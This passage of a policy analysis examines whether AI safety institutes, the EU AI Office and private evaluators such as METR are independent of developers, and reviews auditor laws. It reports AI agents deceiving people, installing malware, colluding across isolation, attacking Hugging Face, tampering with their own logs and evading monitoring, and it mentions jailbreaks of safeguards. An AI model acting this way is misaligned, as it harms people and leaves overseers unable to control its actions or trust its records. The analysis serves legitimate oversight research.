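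Congress also uses fellows paid by outside organizations. In 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a scientific society's program that placed AI experts in Senate offices. It also reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress and federal agencies and has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. The first program raises the worry that industry is buying influence, and Horizon raises a similar worry about a movement with its own view of AI risk. Horizon says that its funders do not choose the fellows or where they work.

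Governments need technical staff funded by outside organisations. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no funding or require an outside organisation to pay. Another expert said that companies may pay for technical staff because badly designed rules are bad for business. But a former congressional staffer thought that more technical expertise sometimes made an office less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because these staff favour industry, or because they can see that an extreme rule would not work.

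The published evidence shows who paid, but not whether any fellow changed a decision to please a funder. A government could avoid the problem by paying for the posts itself. Failing that, it could pool money from several funders and let someone other than the funders pick the fellows, similar to the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat.

### The EU AI Office and its Scientific Panel

The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of the three bodies that can rely on compulsory powers. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, and the four months from then to December are too short a time to judge how firmly it will use its powers against a large developer.

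The Office had more than 125 staff by 2025, including lawyers, policy officers and technical specialists. It belongs to the Commission department that promotes the development and use of AI in Europe, so one organisation again both oversees and promotes AI. The Office hires on the EU's ordinary pay scales and, like the other two bodies, competes with developers for specialists. EU staff rules require former officials to report any new job they take within two years of leaving. Their former institution can forbid the job if it relates to their recent work and conflicts with the institution's interests.

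The AI Act requires members of the Scientific Panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. A 2025 Commission regulation allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the Commission can then use its powers to investigate.

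The panel provides some external challenge, since its experts can raise problems that the Office has missed or ignored, but the Commission decides whether to investigate. The outsiders who clearly changed results in nuclear power and interest-rate policy could vote or delay a licence, and the panel can do neither.

It may also be hard to find 60 experts who are more than formally independent. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described standing in a circle of people at a conference on fairness in computing who were all very critical of corporate influence. When the interviewee asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, a large share had. A rule against current ties would not remove the effect of such past affiliations. Academics also often need a company's computers, data or grants to study large models.

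The Office's most important product so far is a code of practice, which tells developers how to comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting, nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and developers had separate meetings with the drafters. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protection for human rights became optional. Many developers wanted a shift in that direction, but calling it capture would also require showing that the earlier drafts served the public better and that pressure from companies caused the change. Drafters also drop requirements for other reasons, such as discovering that nobody knows how to test for them.

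Political pressure on the Office comes mainly from the Commission's leadership. In October 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, openly called for deregulation, according to Birhane and colleagues. The Office's staff report to her through the Commission's hierarchy, and the Act gives them no separate legal protection from her priorities. The Act requires a review by August 2028 of whether the Office has enough powers and resources, but the Commission, which the Office is part of, will conduct it.

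### Findings that developers would not have wanted

An overseer shows more independence by publishing bad news about a company than by promising to be impartial. A report that a developer's safeguards failed or its model misbehaved is better evidence of independence than a report that the model is extremely capable, which the developer may welcome as publicity.

AISI has published both kinds. In August 2026 it described a test of Anthropic's Mythos model in which the model, without being told to, tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. AISI said it had never seen such autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. This is the best evidence that AISI will publicly embarrass a developer it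 depends on for access. Anthropic's refusals to submit new models came a few weeks later. They do not appear to have been retaliation, since press reports attribute them to the White House and they concerned OpenAI's models too.

On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" in its report on the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result is better evidence of the models' capability than of AISI's willingness to contradict a company, because OpenAI had already warned that one of the two models might be dangerous in this way.

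The report is better evidence of AISI's honesty about its own work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and one standard Windows protection was disabled. AISI also admitted that it had misconfigured a router, which gave the models an easier start than intended. An organisation that only wanted to impress or alarm people would have had good reason to leave that out.

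Much else stays private. AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint, and in 2024 AISI said it would publish only selected results and leave out commercially sensitive details. It usually tells developers about a weakness so that they can fix it. In one case, its red team got around the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. CAISI works in a similar way. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found security flaws in one of its products, after OpenAI had fixed them. Publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but waiting for the fix also lets the company present the episode as a successful partnership.

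Some unwelcome findings reach the public without a company's name. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and its staff showed a New York Times reporter how to get one system to give dangerous instructions. The newspaper agreed not to name the system, for safety reasons. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported that its investigators had got four leading chatbots to produce viable attack plans. It labelled the chatbots A to D, so readers can't tell which company's model produced which plan, as Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* explains. Readers do know that all four failed, but customers can't see which company did worst, so companies have less reason to compete on safety.

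The GAO's test shows another way to avoid depending on developers. At the request of a senator from the opposition party, its investigators covertly tested the ordinary consumer versions. They did not ask for the developers' consent, so the developers could not withdraw it. However, covert tests only cover models that the public can already use, so they come too late to influence a release. An institute could combine the two methods by testing early with permission and then covertly checking whether the released version behaves the same way.

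There is no well-documented case of AISI, CAISI or the AI Office softening a finding to please a developer. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has published an inquiry into an AI body comparable to those that produced the evidence about softened findings at the New York Fed and the IMF. Those investigators could interview staff and, at the IMF, read internal documents.

### The case for hiring from developers

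Governments hire from developers because most of the expertise is there. Hatheway writes that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hatheway also reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which owns close to 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. An institute that refused to hire from these companies would have far fewer candidates.

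An institute without its own experts would probably rely on the companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Japan's nuclear regulators similarly let better-informed plant operators shape the rules. Experts hired from a developer may still sympathise with it, but they no longer work for it and can tell when its current employees are leaving something out.

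AISI's own leaders make the same case. Beaumont (2025), then its director, praises colleagues "with direct experience of the frontiers of AI" in *Our 2025 year in review*. A director has reason to praise his staff, so the institute's results are better evidence. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received Mythos for testing in April 2026, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Other governments then wanted to learn from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Few organisations outside the companies could have produced AISI's December 2025 report on trends in AI capabilities, which drew on two years of the institute's own tests, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

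None of this proves that people who had worked at AI developers were essential. AISI also has more money than its counterparts, and nobody knows how an equally well-funded institute without such people would have done. The Zero Energy test suggests that some of the necessary knowledge comes from elsewhere. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, helped to review its design. People can learn to defend a network without a career at an AI developer, although learning to get the best performance out of a new model probably requires one, or at least benefits from it.

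The test also showed a limit to AISI's expertise. AISI designed Zero Energy to be its hardest test, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The institute had not expected such fast progress. People with experience at the frontier can still misjudge where it will be in a few months, and they may all err in the same direction.

### What staff biographies can and cannot tell us

The studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers found that people who moved to industry could be lenient or strict, depending on whom they hoped to work for. An official's CV is therefore an unreliable guide to their judgement, but critics often rely on it because CVs are public and evaluations are mostly secret.

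The backgrounds of AISI's staff can also support opposite accusations. The Mint column says that AISI's London base keeps it away from the financial and ideological bubble of Silicon Valley, but that its staff come from OpenAI, Anthropic and AI safety organisations. It adds that they privately worry about the safety of new models, and that many want the government to intervene more. This might reassure someone who fears capture by industry, but someone who fears groupthink might wonder whether anyone at AISI would argue that a frightening result had a mundane explanation.

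Each suspicion would need evidence of a different kind:

| What is documented | What people infer from it | What would test the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Many AISI staff used to work for developers | They go easier on their old employers | Have former employees and other staff score the same results separately |
| The American institute's first director joined Anthropic | She favoured Anthropic in office | Compare how the institute treated Anthropic and its rivals before she left |
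| Many AISI staff worry about AI risk | They see danger where there is none | Include harmless models in blind tests and count the false alarms |
| Outside organisations pay some government staff | Those staff serve the funder | Compare their advice with that of colleagues on the government payroll |

An institute could do the blind scoring with its existing staff. Suppose ten evaluators had worked for a developer and ten had not, and all 20 rated the danger shown by the same 30 anonymised test results, some of them from that developer's models. If the former employees gave lower ratings than their colleagues only to their old employer's models, that would suggest loyalty, although they might also recognise the models and know something about them that the others didn't. If they gave lower ratings to everything, a shared outlook would be the more likely cause. If all 20 agreed on ratings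 that later proved wrong, the institute's problem would be correlated errors.

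## Evidence on private evaluators of AI models

Private evaluators depend on developers even more than the government institutes do, because no minister can negotiate access for them. But some of these evaluators publish the terms they work under, and in August 2026 two of them admitted that they had kept companies' goodwill in mind while writing a report.

### What developers control

An evaluator needs access to a model, information about it and enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed public evaluation reports in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and found that developers often limit all three. Many evaluators get only "black-box" access, which lets them question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem). "Grey-box" access also lets them see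 some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. "White-box" access lets them inspect everything and retrain the model to see what it can do. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted aim, the only team that failed was the one that could only talk to the model.

Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, while the longest assessments last more than 20 working days. The extra time matters most for detecting rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 long conversations, and an evaluator can run 200 conversations a day. The evaluator has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in five days, and a 98 per cent chance in 20 days. The developer also decides how fast an outsider can use the model, and often supplies the computing credits to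 pay for the conversations.

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues mention that an outsider could work out a model's size from its word probabilities, and that someone who evaluates two companies could carry know-how from one to the other. Evaluators are also attractive targets for theft. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think that measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, could contain most of the risk, but they argue by analogy and did not test these measures at an AI developer.

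The EU's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in capability, and white-box access with full information when the decision to release depends on the result. If evaluators stated the level in each report, readers could judge how much to trust a clean result.

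A developer can also decide whether the public hears about a result. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR 2026). OpenAI had supplied two versions of the model and let METR read the raw chain of thought. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before it appeared. METR disclosed this in the post's first lines. A company that dislikes its bond rating can go to another agency next time, but OpenAI could have held up the post itself.

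Few evaluators have avoided this dependence. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026 and shows that companies took part in 19. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

### METR's money and connections

METR is a non-profit funded mainly by donations, and it says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It was previously open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

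METR does accept free use of developers' models. In one investigation in 2026 it used about $400,000 worth of credits from OpenAI, around 0.6 per cent of the $71 million. METR could therefore have bought the credits if OpenAI had refused to give them, but not the unreleased models or the confidential records. Developers' power over METR thus comes much more from access than from money.

The sharpest attack on METR's independence was a long post on X by Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack. He published it on 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, and it drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated his claims without checking them. Bass alleges that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds Anthropic shares that help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient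 Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which support METR. He says METR then gives Anthropic favourable reviews, while journalism funded by the same donors spreads alarm about AI and raises the value of the shares.

Some of these links are real. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares, which Forbes estimates could amount to 0.8 per cent of the company and be worth more than $7 billion. The link between that money and METR is weaker. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, although its list ends with "many others". Open Philanthropy did recommend about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

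Bass could have pointed to a more direct link between METR and Anthropic. METR's list includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early round of investment in Anthropic. Two other listed donors, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, are close to effective altruism. There are also personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and its researchers include Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic.

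METR's published policies answer part of the charge. According to Protos, METR states in its conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that names a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not remove. Outsiders cannot fully check this, however. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system of six secrecy levels that covers the organisation's funding and its relations with developers.

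METR's treatment of Anthropic is better evidence about capture than its list of donors. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI later found vulnerabilities there too. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Cotra said Anthropic had, by her reading, already crossed a threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

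Bass could accept the November study, since he thinks alarm about AI benefits Anthropic. It is harder to explain why an evaluator captured by Anthropic would publicly report weaknesses in the company's defences. METR could still be biased in a subtler way, such as by describing a flaw at Anthropic more gently than an equally serious one at OpenAI. Someone would have to compare the full reports to both companies to find out.

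### The charge of a monoculture

Evaluators with no obligations to a developer may still all think alike. In 2026, Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, whom Kalkar and colleagues cite, accused evaluators of being a "monoculture". ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, also disputes that the evaluators are independent.

METR's own account of its work gives some support to the concern about groupthink. METR exists to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. It has a small paid contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing loss of control, and it is a partner of AISI, which also funds it. It also belongs to an advisory consortium of CAISI's parent agency and to California's cybersecurity task force. Several bodies that look independent of one another may therefore rely on METR's methods and make correlated errors.

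METR has also advised developers on their safety policies, and it says many companies adopted policies based on an approach it had prototyped. When METR reviews a company's risk report, it is partly judging how well its own idea works. An evaluator in that position might easily notice that a company had broken its policy but overlook that the policy required the wrong thing.

The simplest defence is that some evaluators have to specialise, and METR has never claimed to cover every harm from AI. It says it needs people who keep up with frontier safety research and might otherwise work for developers, and such people will often have similar training. The critics also have interests at stake, since Kalkar and all three co-authors work at organisations, such as Humane Intelligence, that could gain work from the broader kind of evaluation they recommend.

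Shared views could affect which questions evaluators ask or how they answer them. The choice of questions is easy to see in published reports. METR's list has many assessments of autonomous agents and none of, for example, software that decides who gets a loan. This gap is a fault in the oversight system only if nobody else does the missing assessments.

Showing that shared views had changed an evaluator's result would take an experiment. METR warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its own analytical choices. It could give the raw records of such a test to a second team, recruited from people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, and have both teams commit to their analytical choices before seeing the result. If METR put the model's limit at tasks that take a person ten hours and the sceptics put it at four, their different views about AI risk would be a plausible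 reason, and the teams could work out which choices produced the difference. If both got about ten hours, the shared views would be affecting what METR chooses to study but not its measurements.

The November study of Anthropic is a weaker test. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evaluators reported a result that contradicted their expectations, which counts against groupthink on this question, although a sceptical team with the same data might have reached a lower figure.

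### How METR and Redwood edited their Hugging Face report

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test in which the company had meant to keep them apart. Some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, to investigate. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

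OpenAI had agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other nonpublic information. The private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. A statement on the cover says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

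OpenAI's comments covered more than confidential information, and in response the researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They explained in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" while they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but that they stood by their substantive claims.

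Few overseers have admitted this much. The pressure resembles the one Kwak described among bank regulators, but these researchers had noticed it and had thought about the downsides of giving in. Their reasoning is defensible, since a slightly gentler report could be worthwhile if a harsher one would have kept outsiders away from the next three incidents. But the same reasoning applies to every report, so readers would always get the gentler version and couldn't tell how much gentler it was.

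The relationship did produce evidence. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a fuller set of records on the last visit. Their findings were also unflattering. For example, they described agents trying to tamper with the records of their own actions.

The agreed scope may have protected OpenAI more than any change of tone. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The researchers could therefore describe in detail what the agents had done, but could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless before the attack or honest after it. OpenAI covered those subjects in its own report, which METR and Redwood did not see before publication.

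This case offers some of the evidence of capture that Carpenter and Moss look for, since OpenAI pressed for changes and got them. But no finding is known to have changed. Comparing the drafts could show whether one did, as with the IMF evaluators' report on Argentina, but so far only the authors and OpenAI are known to have the earlier versions.

The terms have varied a good deal from one evaluation to the next:

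| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June | Approve or reject the post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Hugging Face attack, published in August | Remove non-public information | That nothing else important was missing, and that it had changed the tone |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, published in October | Limit publication to a broad summary and redact it | That it could not disclose specific redactions on its own |
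| Research speed at Anthropic, published in November | Redact the report | That some of the key findings behind its conclusions were missing |

METR and Redwood took part in a trial of embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test whether agents could escape OpenAI's monitoring. The researchers saw internal code and documents, but they were always escorted and used OpenAI computers that stayed in the building. They found a trick that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

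### The argument over who controls publication

The promises of September 2026 went much further than that trial. Amodei said embedded evaluators should have "employee-like access" and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access, and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the signatories demanded that evaluators control their findings, have broad access to the laboratories and be protected from retaliation. A developer can put the first two conditions in a contract, but protection from retaliation is harder to specify because a company can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a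 reason.

Negotiations soon revealed differences between the companies' promises and the contracts. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until the two sides knew each other better. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports and said that it only redacted confidential information.

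Under Anthropic's distinction, an evaluator would have to satisfy the company it judges before it could publish freely. The companies were also discussing a ban on embedded teams working inside two laboratories at once. Such a ban would protect secrets, but each team would depend on a single developer for access and could not compare developers' practices.

Anthropic chose Faculty, a British AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is outside the circle of safety non-profits, so the choice partly answers the charge of a monoculture. But it raises the older question of commercial independence, because Accenture has been Anthropic's partner in selling Claude-based services since December 2025. Kalkar and colleagues also class Faculty's work as an evaluation that the developer commissions and pays for. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told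 Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. When Anthropic announced its choice, the two companies had not yet settled what Faculty would see or how it would report.

METR got wider access at Anthropic. Protos mentions an eight-week agreement from September that covers employees and internal transcripts. In October, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have office space, hardware and internal tools, and that employees should share information with them except in a few categories, such as the internal design of models. This comes fairly close to Amodei's promise on access, but it did not guarantee publication, as the redactions in the November study show. Deeper access may lead to more redaction, because the evaluator's best evidence is then more likely to be secret.

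### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on a developer's employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking details about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. According to The Wall Street Journal, its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says that the three broke clear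 policies and that the breach went further than they had admitted in public. OpenAI also denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was actually fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

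Neither side has published evidence that would settle this. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them out of habit. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism before, which counts slightly in its favour. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. That tolerance is consistent with a dismissal over secrets, but also with a company that minds criticism less than it minds outsiders learning the details.

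The case also runs counter to the usual worry about the revolving door. Korbak worked at AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research when they led a well-known 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning. Both then joined a developer, and by their account they spent their last months there arguing for more outside scrutiny.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Employees who do not know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal will probably tell METR less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing what its staff may and may not discuss with evaluators, much as Anthropic did when it named the categories of information its employees should not share.

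### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described the access as "deep" and said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. The details are in the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length.

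| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
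| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of trained models are good enough | Six weeks, and no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see much less than an employee can. None of them can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo may speak to people whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee could hardly use that route to report a problem quietly.

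OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to meet other employees. It also linked the agreements to the White House accord, which calls for independent assessment but does not specify a method. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they do not match Altman's promise. Balesni has said that colleagues had no good answer when he asked why evaluators were still haggling over small improvements in access after Altman had committed to it.

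The terms have improved most on redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood could not reveal specific redactions on their own in the summer trial. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that OpenAI can still withhold material from Apollo for security, commercial or technical reasons. If the evidence for a conclusion is missing, outsiders may be unable to retrace how Apollo reached it.

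The choice of subjects is a more serious limit. All four assessments concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors catch misbehaviour. None checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour that included internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower, though METR can set its own priorities within the one training run. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further eight weeks of work in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. That would come closer to checking OpenAI's own conduct.

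Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. It will help OpenAI debug its training, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence. But an offer to buy an assessor is a larger inducement than any fee or job, and the payment rules that METR follows would not cover it.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo plans two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and one on testing, internal use and detection. Readers will be able to count the refusals Apollo reports, which could show how the arrangement works in practice.

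## Safeguards in AI laws and proposals

OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its four evaluators. A law could set the terms for every developer and evaluator in advance. So far, American laws and bills mostly restrict who may work as an evaluator, through rules about financial ties and employment. Most still let the developer choose and pay the evaluator, and few of the rules would help if all the available evaluators thought alike.

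### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two bills about AI auditors. SB 813 creates an official designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 sets rules of conduct for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law.

Accounts of SB 813 differ because legislators rewrote it several times. The early drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft created a state commission on AI safety. Legislators dropped all of these provisions, but the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still mentions the commission, which is absent from the final text printed below it.

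Under the final text, a state agency must write the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. This deadline applies only to the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for IVOs to obtain designation. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must not rely on that company for its operations or management. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending IVOs for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

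Developers don't have to hire an IVO and have only a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The presumption in the early drafts would have benefited developers more, giving them more reason to look for a lenient certifier. The cuts may also have won over opponents. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the state Senate passed the commission version 31 to 7 in January and accepted the final one 39 to 0.

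AB 1405 deals with personal conflicts in more detail. From 2029 only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, and the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives them four main rules:

1. An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count.
2. An auditor may not judge its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the company.
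3. Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
4. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The last two rules apply before and during an audit, but not after it. An earlier draft, which ETO's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* quotes, barred auditors from taking a job with the company within 12 months of finishing the audit. A legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 1405*, lists the same ban. The final law does not include it, so an auditor can apply for a job at the company immediately after finishing a favourable report.

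Legislators removed the ban that addressed the better-documented danger, which is that officials will favour future employers. Patent examiners favoured firms that later hired them, while studies of whether officials favour previous employers have had mixed results. There is still a case for leaving the ban out, because it might have discouraged some of the few people who can do this work.

Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically count as meeting the independence rules. Those standards are older and more detailed than any in AI auditing. The exemption gives large accounting firms an advantage over small specialist evaluators, who must show that they meet the new rules.

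Neither law requires anyone to publish an audit. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the report must describe any gaps in the evidence and anything the auditor could not assess. IVOs also report every year to the agency and the legislature. Those reports cover the IVOs' methods, governance and funding, not their findings about particular developers.

### Illinois, Connecticut and the European Union

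Kalkar and colleagues report that the Illinois law, SB 315, requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies but names no authority to license them. Developers will therefore presumably choose their own auditors, so when audits become mandatory in 2028, they can avoid auditors known to be strict.

In Connecticut's pilot, by contrast, the state's Department of Consumer Protection will pick the IVOs, which will assess AI systems against standards that the state sets. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, but participation is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can stay away. The state could still learn from the pilot by recording how often each IVO passes similar systems, since an unusually high pass rate would be an early sign of leniency.

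Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of its Scientific Panel, to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. These experts must be independent of every AI provider, while California's rules require independence only from the company under audit. An expert who consults for Anthropic therefore could not evaluate an OpenAI model for the Commission. The Commission must also ensure a fair balance of gender and nationality on the panel. This is one of the few rules in force about the make-up of a group of evaluators, though experts from 27 countries may all have learned the same methods.

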